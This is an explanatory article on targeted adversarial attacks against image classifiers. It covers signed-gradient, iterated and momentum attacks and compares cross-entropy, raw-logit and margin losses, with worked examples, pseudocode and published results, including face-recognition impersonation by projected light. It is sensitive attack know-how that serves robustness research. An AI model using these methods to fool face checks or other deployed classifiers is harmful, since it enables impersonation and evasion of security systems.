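# Targeted adversarial attacks: pushing a classifier's input towards a chosen wrong class

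## What it means to aim an attack at a chosen class

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually by very little, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, a person still sees a cat in the altered photograph, but the model labels it a truck. In a targeted adversarial attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label beforehand. If the chosen label is "truck" and the model labels the cat a dog, the attack has failed. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues with independently discovering, in 2013, an effective way to compute adversarial examples for neural networks. Much of the work since then has used images, where an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, which isn't possible with a word.

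### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide these by 255 to scale them to between 0 and 1. In their largest experiments, Carlini and Wagner (2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*) attacked Inception v3, a network that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers.

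The network puts this list through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, using weights that training has fixed, and typically applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. Out of the last layer comes one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into probabilities that sum to one:

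$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit too.

For example, a three-class classifier might give an image a logit of 6 for its true class, 1 for the attacker's target class and 3 for the third class. Softmax exponentiates these logits, giving about 403.4, 2.7 and 20.1, and divides each result by their sum, 426.2. The probabilities are then about 0.947 for the true class, 0.006 for the target and 0.047 for the third class, so the classifier labels the image correctly. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

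Training uses a single number to measure how wrong an output is, usually the cross-entropy loss. For a given class, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives that class. In the example, it is 0.055 for the true class, 3.055 for the third class and 5.055 for the target. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss of the true class, while an attacker adjusts the pixels and leaves the weights unchanged.

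### Leaving one region or entering another

Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its true class, $x'$ for the altered image and $C(x')$ for the label that the classifier gives it. Let $D$ be some measure of distance between images, and let $\epsilon$ be the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. An untargeted attack succeeds if

$$C(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad D(x, x') \leq \epsilon.$$

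A targeted attack with target class $t \neq y$ succeeds if

$$C(x') = t \quad \text{and} \quad D(x, x') \leq \epsilon.$$

In both cases $x'$ must remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) expresses both goals as one condition, that the label must fall in a set $\mathcal{T}$. This set contains only $t$ for a targeted attack and every class except $y$ for an untargeted one. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, a targeted attack therefore has one acceptable label, while an untargeted attack has 999.

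Some papers, such as *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), define an adversarial example by a change in the model's prediction, without referring to the true class. This differs from a definition that uses the true class only on images the model already gets wrong. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right 80% of the time, an attacker who accepts the easiest wrong class doesn't need to change the other 20% of images. For ImageNet, they therefore attacked only images that the network already labelled correctly.

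The space of all possible images has one dimension for each of the 268,203 numbers, and the classifier divides this space into regions, one per class. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, define a targeted example as an input that starts in one class and ends up in the region of another particular class. An untargeted attack can cross the border of the true class's region anywhere, but a targeted attack has to finish inside one particular region, which may be small or far away and may not touch the true class's region. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) illustrates a case where other classes lie between the two regions, and notes that targeted examples are usually farther from the original input than untargeted ones.

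Suppose a perturbation moves the three logits to 3.5 for the true class, 2 for the target and 4 for the third class. The label is now the third class, so an untargeted attack has succeeded and the targeted one has failed, even though the target's logit has doubled and its probability has risen from 0.006 to about 0.078. A targeted attack succeeds only when the margin, which is the target logit minus the largest logit among the other classes, is positive. Here the margin has risen from 1 − 6 = −5 to 2 − 4 = −2. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) draws the same contrast with probabilities: an untargeted attack need only lower the model's confidence in the original label, whereas a targeted one must raise the target's probability while keeping every other class's probability down.

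### How large a change counts as small

Researchers mostly measure the change with one of three distances. One of these, the L-infinity distance, is the largest change to any single value in the image. Under an L-infinity limit of 16 out of 255, an attack may change every value in the image by up to 16, so a red value of 100 may end up anywhere from 84 to 116. A value of 250 can rise only to 255, the highest value the image allows.

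The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. It allows a large change in a few places or a faint one everywhere. The L0 distance ignores the size of the changes and counts the pixels that differ. (Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once, however many of its three colours have changed.)

These budgets don't convert simply into one another. If every value of an Inception v3 image moved by the full 16 steps, the L2 distance would be about 32.5, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attacks on the same network needed L2 distances of roughly 1. None of the three measures closely matches human vision. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this, and use them because earlier attacks and defences did.

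### Which wrong class

The difficulty of a targeted attack depends considerably on which wrong class is the target. Carlini and Wagner use three rules: pick a wrong class at random, attack every wrong class and report the one that took the least change, or do the same and report the one that took the most. For ImageNet, they estimated the two extremes from a sample of 100 classes to save time. Another way to get a hard target is to choose the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability for the original image. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* instead targets the classes that the model ranks second to fifth.

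The following averages come from Carlini and Wagner's attacks on Inception v3, over 1,000 ImageNet images:

| Distance | Untargeted | Random target | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels changed) | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| L-infinity | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

All of these attacks reached their goal, so they differ in difficulty only by the size of the change they needed. Measured in L2, reaching a random target took a change three times as large as causing any error, and reaching the least likely class took one about seven times as large. Even so, an L-infinity change of 0.01 is between two and three steps out of 255, so a budget of 16 steps is generous for an attacker with full access to an undefended network.

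Carlini and Wagner set untargeted attacks aside with a remark in a footnote: such an attack is just a quicker, and often less accurate, way of attacking every class in turn and keeping the closest result. The reasoning is short. Any point outside the region of the true class lies in the region of some wrong class. So if $d_t$ is the smallest change that produces class $t$, the smallest change that produces any error is

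$$d_{\text{untargeted}} = \min_{t \neq y} d_t.$$

This holds for the true minima, which a real search may miss. A single untargeted search has no fixed target class and can end in one that is not the nearest. Running one search per class guards against that but requires 999 searches per image on ImageNet. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) instead starts with an untargeted search and records which wrong class leads at each step. Once the same class has led for a set number of steps in a row, the search switches to a targeted attack on that class.

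How much more an attack must change the input to reach a chosen label varies with the data and the model. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained classifiers on three image collections with 10 to 30 classes each, at four resolutions, and attacked the most robust network they had for each combination. They recorded the mean squared error (the squared L2 distance divided by the number of values) needed for a 90% success rate. Averaged over target classes, targeted attacks needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the error of untargeted ones, and 3.0 to 6.5 times for the hardest target class. The square roots of these factors give the ratios of L2 distances, roughly 1.5 to 2.0 and 1.7 to 2.5, which are well below the three and seven on ImageNet. Part of the gap may come from the number of classes, since the nearest of 999 wrong classes is likely to be closer than the nearest of nine. But the attacks and networks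 also differ, so the comparison is only rough.

The same paper gives a theoretical reason to expect the extra distance a targeted attack needs to matter less as images get larger. If the target's region fills at least a share $V_0$ of the input space, an additional L2 distance of about $\sqrt{\ln(1/V_0)/\pi}$ is enough to give a targeted attack the same guarantee as an untargeted one. For a region that fills one thousandth of the space, this is about 1.5, whatever the number of pixels. The distance available to the untargeted attack, for a fixed error per value, grows with the square root of the number of values, so the addition becomes a smaller fraction of it.

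The proof assumes that the images of each class spread fairly evenly through the space, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' own measurements show that real classes cluster so tightly that guarantees of this type become empty at realistic perturbation sizes. The claim therefore rests on the experiments. In these, the ratio of targeted to untargeted error mostly fell as resolution rose, though on one of the three collections it went back up, from 2.3 at 128 by 128 pixels to 3.9 at 400 by 400. The researchers attribute this increase to numerical noise in very small perturbations.

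### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's parameters to compute its gradients. The gradient of a loss shows how fast the loss would rise or fall with a slight change to any one value in the image. NIST's broader definition assumes the attacker also has the training data. Few real attackers have this much knowledge, and NIST studies the case mainly because it tests a system against the worst adversary it could face.

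A black-box attacker has no access to the model's parameters or gradients, but can attack it in two main ways. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or obtains a source model, runs a white-box attack on it, and tries the result on the model they want to fool. The attacker can also query that model directly and learn from its outputs. Such an attack is score-based if the outputs include probabilities or logits, and decision-based if they contain only the final label, which gives the attacker much less information.

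Some attackers only need the classifier to be wrong. *FACESEC* (2021) gives the example of a terrorist who needs to get past a face-recognition check and doesn't care whose name comes up. In face recognition, this is called dodging. Someone who wants to unlock another person's laptop has to be recognized as that person. This is called impersonation, and it is a targeted attack. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), dodging should in theory be easier than impersonation because it should take less change to the face.

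Impersonation is nonetheless feasible in the physical world. In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020), 25 people each tried to pass as the actor Rowan Atkinson while a projector cast a computed pattern of light onto their faces. With white-box access, 23 succeeded against the recognition network FaceNet and 21 against another, SphereFace. Against a commercial system, which the researchers could attack only as a black box, 15 succeeded. All of them targeted the same famous face, so the figures are a poor guide to how hard it would be to impersonate someone else.

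## Lowering the loss of the target class

A classifier's label is a poor guide for an attacker, because it stays the same under almost every tiny change to the image and then switches all at once. The oldest targeted attacks therefore follow a quantity that changes smoothly, the cross-entropy loss of the target class:

$$J(x', t) = -\log p_t(x')$$

With white-box access, an attacker can compute the gradient of $J$ with respect to every value in the image. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, as computing the weights' gradients does in training. The attacker then changes each value in the direction that lowers the loss.

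Lowering the loss doesn't guarantee that the classifier will predict the target class. If the loss is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the target class has more than half of the probability and must be the predicted label. If it is above $\ln m$, where $m$ is the number of classes, the target has a probability below $1/m$, so some other class must have a higher one. Between these values, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this range runs from 0.69 to 6.91.

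In the earlier three-class example, the perturbation roughly halved the target's loss, from 5.06 to 2.56. But the loss was still above $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, so the target's probability was below 1/3 and another class had a higher probability.

### Searching for the nearest image with the target label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, set no perturbation budget. They looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that produces the target label:

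$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+r) = t, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

The condition on the label gives an optimizer no gradient to follow, so they put the target's loss in its place and made distance a penalty. In Carlini and Wagner's restatement, the problem becomes

$$\text{minimize } c\,\|r\|_2^2 + J(x+r, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n.$$

They solved this with box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimizer that uses its last few gradients to estimate how the function curves. The box constraint keeps every value between 0 and 1.

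The constant $c$ sets the price of distance. If it is very high, the best solution barely changes the image and the label stays as it was. If it is very low, the attack reaches the target label but changes the image more than it had to. An outer line search therefore solves the problem repeatedly, lowering $c$ after a miss and raising it after a hit, and keeps the closest image that has the target label. (Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the minimum $c$ that works. Since $c$ multiplies the distance, a smaller value only makes the label easier to reach, so Carlini and Wagner's description, a search for the $c$ that gives the closest adversarial example, makes more sense.)

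This procedure would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, with a single valley, but a neural network's loss isn't, so the result is only an approximation. Szegedy and colleagues still found a nearby adversarial example for every image they tried, on all the networks they studied. In one set they show, AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, labels every altered image "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps out of 255.

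An attack can also omit the distance penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, set the penalty's weight to zero and ran the Adam optimizer from the original image. In their untargeted attacks, small steps still led to an adversarial example close to the original. With larger steps and 100 iterations, their targeted attacks reached the chosen label on all 100 test images for each of five ImageNet networks. The root-mean-square change was large, at about 23 out of 255.

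### One signed step

L-BFGS has to compute many gradients for each value of $c$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a method that needs only one, the fast gradient sign method. Their version was untargeted and raised the loss of the true class:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The formula comes from treating the loss as linear close to $x$. Under an L-infinity budget, each input value can move by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others, so the best way to lower a linear loss is to move every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers it. The sign of the gradient determines that direction, and the gradient's size doesn't matter.

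Many small changes to an image can add up to a large change in a logit. Suppose that moving any one of the 268,203 numbers in an Inception v3 image by a single step changes some logit by 0.00001. Moving all of them in the helpful direction changes the logit by about 2.7, whereas moving each up or down at random typically changes it by about 0.005, because the effects mostly cancel. This is why Goodfellow and colleagues argue that nearly linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to produce adversarial examples.

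A targeted version needs two alterations: the target class replaces the true class, and the sign of the step is reversed, because the attacker now wants the loss to fall. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give it as

$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, t)).$$

With a budget of 16 steps out of 255, a value of 100 with a gradient of +0.002 goes down to 84. A value of 180 with a gradient of −0.0001 goes up to 196, the same distance, although its gradient is twenty times smaller. A value of 254 with a gradient of −0.03 would go up to 270, so the attack clips it to 255.

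### Many small steps

The obvious refinement is to take a small step, compute the gradient again at the new image, and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this iterated attack. After each step it clips every value, so that the image stays valid and within the budget:

$$\text{Clip}(x') = \min\{255,\; x + \epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x - \epsilon,\; x'\}\}$$

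In pseudocode, the targeted form is:

```
given: image x with values from 0 to 255, target class t,
       budget ε, step size α, number of steps N

x' ← x
repeat N times:
    g  ← gradient of J(x', t) with respect to x'
    x' ← x' − α · sign(g)
    x' ← Clip(x')
return x'
```

They set $\alpha$ to 1, so each step moved a value by one unit, and took $\min(\epsilon + 4,\ 1.25\epsilon)$ steps. For a budget of 16, this gives 20 steps, enough for a value to reach the edge of its allowed range with four steps to spare. They chose the rule by rough judgement, to keep the amount of computation manageable.

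The following table shows the seventeenth of those 20 steps for four values of an image:

| | Value A | Value B | Value C | Value D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 180 | 254 | 60 |
| After 16 steps | 84 | 190 | 255 | 64 |
| Gradient now | +0.002 | +0.0001 | −0.03 | −0.004 |
| After the signed step | 83 | 189 | 256 | 65 |
| After clipping | 84 | 189 | 255 | 65 |

Clipping holds A at the edge of the budget and C at the top of the valid range. B had been rising, but its gradient has changed sign, so it now starts to fall, a correction that a one-step attack can't make.

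Kurakin and colleagues' iterative least-likely class method targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the original image. They chose this target because untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. The least likely class usually has little in common with the true one, so a successful attack causes a more obvious error, such as mistaking a dog for an aeroplane.

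A common variant, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point within the budget. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* and the work that followed it kept the same basic method. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) still lists the one-step, iterated, random-start and momentum attacks as the typical methods.

### Why one step misses

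Carlini and Wagner compared the two methods in 2016 on undefended networks for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNet. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, and the ImageNet network was Inception v3.

| Images | Target class | One step | Iterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random | 42% | 100% |
| MNIST | Hardest | 0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 51% | 100% |
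| CIFAR-10 | Hardest | 1% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Random | 2% | 99% |
| ImageNet | Least likely | 0% | 98% |

They counted a success however large the change, and searched over $\epsilon$ for the smallest that worked, so the percentages are not success rates at a fixed budget. When the iterated attack succeeded on ImageNet, it still needed only small changes, with L-infinity averages of 0.01 for random targets and 0.03 for the least likely class, or about 3 and 8 steps out of 255. On the same network, the one-step method caused some error on every image with an average change of only 0.004, but it was almost useless for reaching a chosen class.

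Part of the explanation is in the gradient. Differentiating the target's loss gives

$$\nabla_x J(x, t) = \sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_t,$$

so each class's logit counts in proportion to its current probability. In the three-class example, the weights at the original image are 0.947 for the true class, 0.047 for the third class and −0.994 for the target. A step down this gradient pushes the true logit down almost as hard as it pushes the target's up, and does very little about the third class. If the logits then move to 3.5, 2 and 4, the third class takes the lead and its weight rises to 0.574. An iterated attack would now start to push the third class down, whereas a one-step attack has already finished.

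A longer step doesn't help much, because the gradient describes the network only near the original image. Liu and colleagues found that most of their one-step targeted images never got the target label at any size of change, even from the network they were computed on. They note that a one-step attack searches a single line through the space of images, and that few labels appear along it. They took one photograph of an anemone fish and mapped the labels that five networks gave across a plane through it, with an untargeted gradient direction as one axis and a random direction as the other. Each network gave between 9 and 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the plane. This is only suggestive, because it covers one image and neither axis was a targeted direction, but it fits with the much better one-step results on data with ten classes.

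The same map shows how quickly the gradient becomes unreliable as the input moves. Moving the input in the direction that should make the network more certain of the true class also took it out of that class's region, much sooner than moving it in a random direction did.

Kurakin and colleagues measured the share of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images that Inception v3 labelled correctly under different attack budgets. Without an attack, it labelled about 78% correctly.

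| Attack | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Iterated, towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterated, away from the true class | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

These figures count images that stayed in the true class, so they don't measure how many reached the target. The one-step attack reaches nearly its full effect at a budget of 2, while the iterated targeted attack keeps improving as the budget grows.

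In the earlier experiment, aiming at the least likely class caused far more errors than moving away from the true class, which left a quarter of the images still classified correctly. That quarter probably reflects some detail of the set-up rather than a general rule, because an iterated untargeted attack on Inception v3 with a budget of 16 caused an error on all 1,000 images tested in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017).

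A defence tested only against one-step attacks can look much stronger than it is. Kurakin and colleagues used adversarial training with one-step images aimed at the least likely class. The resulting network labelled 73.9% of such images correctly at a budget of 16, close to its 77.6% on unaltered images. Its accuracy against the iterated version of the same attack was 1.5%.

### Momentum

The drawback of iterating is that it fits the perturbation closely to one network and one exact set of pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images with a perturbation budget of 16 and photographed them with a phone. Among randomly chosen images that had fooled the network, photographing restored the correct label for 12.5% of those made with the untargeted one-step method and 72.2% of those made with the iterated least-likely-class method.

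The standard refinement is momentum, which Dong and colleagues added to make the direction of the steps steadier. The attack keeps a running total $g$ of its gradients and takes the sign of the total:

$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(x'_k, t)}{\|\nabla_x J(x'_k, t)\|_1}, \qquad x'_{k+1} = x'_k - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{k+1})$$

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight earlier gradients get. With $\mu = 0$, this is the plain iterated attack. With $\mu = 1$, the value Dong and colleagues used, it adds up all the gradients so far with equal weight. Suppose one pixel value has a rescaled gradient of 3 units at the first step and −1 at the second. The plain attack would reverse direction at the second step, but with $\mu = 1$ the running total is still +2, so the momentum attack keeps moving the pixel value in the same direction.

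Dong and colleagues divided each gradient by the sum of its absolute values before adding it to the total. The size of the gradient varied a great deal between iterations, so without this step a few large gradients could dominate the total. The plain attack doesn't need this step because it takes the sign of each gradient separately, which discards its size.

In Dong and colleagues' untargeted tests, the plain and momentum attacks both fooled Inception v3, the network under attack, on every image. Momentum helped on networks the attack had not used. Images computed on Inception v3 fooled its successor, Inception v4, 22.8% of the time without momentum and 48.8% with it. The method also won both the untargeted and the targeted attack competitions at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference, but those entries attacked several networks at once, so momentum alone doesn't explain the wins.

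## Raising the target logit or its lead over the other classes

A white-box attacker can also build the attack's loss directly from the logits. With the raw logit loss, the attacker tries to make the target's logit as large as possible, while with the margin loss, the attacker tries to make it larger than every other logit. These two losses and the target's cross-entropy can move the same image in different directions, even though their goals seem similar.

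### Three losses and their gradients

Writing out the logarithm of the softmax formula splits the target's cross-entropy into two terms:

$$J = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The second term, the log-sum-exp of the logits, is a smooth approximation to the largest logit. It always exceeds the largest logit, by at most $\ln m$ for $m$ classes, so cross-entropy is roughly the gap between the largest logit and the target logit.

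The raw logit loss drops the second term:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = -z_t$$

Logit-based attacks were already common when Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) argued in *On Success and Simplicity* that simply raising the target logit works better than using cross-entropy for targeted transfer attacks.

The margin loss comes from Carlini and Wagner, who settled on it after comparing seven objectives. In the form that Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *JMA*, give, it is

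$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\right).$$

The difference inside the brackets is the negative of the margin. The attack stops increasing the margin once it reaches the confidence threshold $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$, it stops as soon as the target has the largest logit, and with $\kappa = 20$, it continues until the target logit leads the next largest by 20.

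The derivatives with respect to each logit are short:

| Loss | Target | Largest competing logit | All other logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $p_t - 1$ | $p_i$ | $p_i$ |
| Raw logit | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin, lead below $\kappa$ | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin, lead above $\kappa$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in the earlier formula for the cross-entropy gradient, these derivatives weight the gradients of the logits. The network determines how each logit responds to the pixels, so the three losses differ only in these weights. A negative weight pushes a logit up and a positive weight pushes it down.

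In the three-class example, the logits start at 6 for the true class, 1 for the target and 3 for the third class. Suppose an attack later brings them to 2, 12 and 4. The weights, in the same order, are:

| Loss | At 6, 1, 3 | At 2, 12, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.947, −0.994, 0.047 | 0.00005, −0.00038, 0.00034 |
| Raw logit | 0, −1, 0 | 0, −1, 0 |
| Margin, $\kappa = 0$ | 1, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
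| Margin, $\kappa = 20$ | 1, −1, 0 | 0, −1, 1 |

At the start, cross-entropy and the margin loss almost agree, because the true class holds nearly all of the probability. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) derives the same approximation for any image to which the model gives a class other than the target a probability of at least 0.9. In the later state, the target has a probability of 0.9996 and its cross-entropy weight is about 2,600 times smaller than at the start, while the raw logit weights are unchanged.

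Tondi and colleagues object that the margin loss handles only two logits at a time. While an attack pushes the largest competing logit down, the next one may be rising, but it doesn't affect the loss until it becomes the largest. They say this is why the loss often needs a long, greedy search. Cross-entropy includes every class, though a class with little probability has little effect on it.

### When a higher target logit doesn't help

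Suppose the attacker can move the image in one of two directions from the starting point. Each step in direction A adds 0, 3 and 5 to the logits of the true, target and third classes. Each step in direction B adds −2, 2 and −2. Multiplying these changes by the weights at 6, 1, 3 gives the rate at which each loss initially falls:

| Loss | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | 3 | 2 |
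| Cross-entropy | 2.75 | 3.97 |
| Margin | 3 | 4 |

The raw logit loss falls faster along A, and the other two losses fall faster along B. Two steps along A take the logits to 6, 7 and 13, so the classifier predicts the third class. The target's logit has risen by six, but its probability has fallen from 0.0064 to 0.0025. Two steps along B take the logits to 2, 5 and −1, and the classifier predicts the target class with a probability of 0.95.

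The raw logit loss fails here because it falls whenever the target's logit rises, regardless of the other logits. It falls even when all three logits rise by the same amount, which changes neither the label nor any probability.

The example is artificial, and how often a real network behaves like this is an empirical question. In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) tracked the logits of 50 images during targeted attacks on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. Under the raw logit loss, the leading competing logits rose considerably over many iterations, but the target's logit rose faster, so its lead kept growing. Part of the attack's effect was to raise all the leading logits together, which did not prevent the classifier from predicting the target.

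Ignoring the competing classes seems to slow an attack down. Ozbulak and colleagues ran targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with several losses, using 1,000 ImageNet images for each, and counted the iterations until the model first predicted the target class. In one experiment they multiplied every gradient by the same constant, and in another they rescaled each step so that the absolute changes to the image always added up to the same total.

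| Loss | Same multiplier | Same total change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 80 | 116 |
| Raw logit | 134 | 80 |
| Margin | 126 | 95 |

The first column mostly reflects how large a step each loss produces, and signed steps are by far the largest. When the steps were the same size, cross-entropy needed about 30% fewer iterations than the raw logit loss. This fits the weights in the three-class example, where cross-entropy pushes the confident true class down as well as pushing the target up.

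By the same reasoning, the margin loss should have been about as fast as cross-entropy, but it was slower than even the raw logit loss. Ozbulak and colleagues gave its two logit gradients separate multipliers, which they adjusted to produce a lead of 20, so the result of 95 iterations is not a clean test of the margin loss as defined above.

### Dividing the logits by a temperature

Weng and colleagues keep cross-entropy but divide every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. This doesn't affect which class has the largest logit. Writing $\hat{p}_i$ for the new probabilities, the weights become

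$$\frac{\partial J_T}{\partial z_i} = \frac{\hat{p}_i}{T} \;\; (i \neq t), \qquad \frac{\partial J_T}{\partial z_t} = -\frac{1 - \hat{p}_t}{T}, \qquad \hat{p}_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

For any two competing classes $i$ and $j$, the ratio of their weights is $e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$. Raising the temperature brings this ratio closer to 1, so the attack spreads its downward push more evenly over the competing classes. At logits of 2, 12 and 4, the push divides as follows:

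| Temperature | Share on the true class | Share on the third class | Weight on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 88% | −0.00038 |
| 5 | 40% | 60% | −0.050 |
| 100 | 49.5% | 50.5% | −0.0065 |

The two extremes of temperature connect cross-entropy to the other losses. Multiplying $J_T$ by $T$ changes the size of its gradient but not the direction, and gives

$$T J_T = -z_t + T \log \sum_j e^{z_j/T}.$$

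As $T$ approaches zero, the second term approaches the largest logit. The expression then becomes the margin loss with $\kappa = 0$, which pushes down only the leading competitor's logit.

At a very high temperature, every $\hat{p}_i$ approaches $1/m$. After multiplication by $T$, the weights approach $1/m$ on each competing class and $1/m - 1$ on the target. If we subtract the target's logit from the average logit, these are the derivatives of that difference with respect to each logit. So a high-temperature attack raises the target's lead over the average logit, which is the same as raising the target's raw logit only if the average stays constant.

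Weng and colleagues argue that it nearly does. A classifier's last layer computes each logit as $z_i = W_i \cdot \phi + b_i$, where $\phi$ is the list of features from the layer before, $W_i$ is the weight vector for class $i$ and $b_i$ is a constant. The gradient with respect to the features is

$$\frac{\partial J_T}{\partial \phi} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_i \hat{p}_i (W_t - W_i) \approx -\frac{W_t}{T} + \frac{1}{mT} \sum_i W_i.$$

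If the sum of the class weight vectors is close to zero, the gradient reduces to $-W_t/T$. This points the same way as the gradient of the raw logit loss, $-W_t$. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient discards the factor $1/T$.

The sum of the weight vectors is likely to be small. The derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits add up to zero, so gradient descent on this loss alone doesn't change the sum. Weight decay, a common training penalty that shrinks all the weights, then pulls it towards zero.

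The three-class example does not meet this condition, because a step in direction A adds 8 to the sum of the logits. That step raises the target's lead over the average logit by only 0.33, while a step in direction B raises it by 2.67. A high-temperature attack would therefore move in direction B, whereas an attack using the raw logit loss would move in direction A.

Even when the total is constant, one competing class can rise faster than the target. For example, if the target is the second of three classes, a step that adds −8, 3 and 5 to their logits leaves the total unchanged. Repeating this step from the starting point soon makes the third class the largest, while the target's raw logit and its lead over the average keep increasing. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) uses a similar constraint in its geometric analysis of attack losses, where the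 logits sum to zero and therefore lie on a plane.

Weng and colleagues' measurements support the approximation for ResNet-50. At temperatures of 50 and 100, the leading logits and the margin changed in almost the same way as under the raw logit loss, and the transfer rates were close.

### The vanishing-gradient explanation

The usual argument for replacing cross-entropy is that its gradient vanishes. Zhao and colleagues point out that its derivative with respect to the target's logit, $-1 + p_t$, shrinks as the attack succeeds, because softmax soon brings $p_t$ close to 1. They conclude that further iterations then achieve little. The raw logit loss has a constant derivative of −1, so the attack can keep improving. Later papers repeat this argument. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) lists vanishing gradients among the particular difficulties of targeted attacks, and *Generating Transferrable Adversarial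 Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025) gives them as a reason for adopting the raw logit loss.

The derivative shrinks, but most of these attacks don't use its size. Zhao and colleagues take signed steps of 2 units out of 255, whatever the length of the gradient. Their momentum term also rescales each gradient, which removes the effect of its size. A gradient 2,600 times smaller than another but in the same direction therefore produces the same step.

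The following calculation shows what is left of cross-entropy once the size is gone. Define the target's log-odds as

$$\ell = \log \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t} = z_t - \log \sum_{i \neq t} e^{z_i}.$$

This resembles the margin, with a smooth maximum over the competing logits in place of the largest one. Cross-entropy is $J = \log(1 + e^{-\ell})$, and differentiating it gives

$$\nabla_x J = -(1 - p_t)\, \nabla_x \ell.$$

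*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a paper on tracing language models' behaviour to their training data, derives the same relation for a model's own weights. The factor $1 - p_t$ is a positive scalar, so it doesn't change the sign of any entry of the gradient. In exact arithmetic, a signed attack on cross-entropy is therefore the same as a signed attack on the log-odds, in which the target's logit always has a weight of 1.

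The size of the gradient matters in some attacks. In those with a distance penalty, such as Szegedy and colleagues' method, the penalty counts for more as the gradient of the loss shrinks, because the penalty doesn't shrink with it. If an attack adds up the cross-entropy gradients of several models before taking the sign, each model's gradient is scaled by its own factor of $1 - p_t$, so the models that the image already fools count for less. But for a signed attack on one model, the explanation must be something else.

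Other results also count against an explanation based on size:

- In Ozbulak and colleagues' experiment with equal steps, the target's logit still levelled off under cross-entropy, even though every step changed the image by the same total amount.
- The margin loss keeps weights of −1 and 1 until the lead reaches $\kappa$. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless found that it transferred consistently worse than the raw logit loss at every $\kappa$ they tried, and early in the attack it did worse than cross-entropy.
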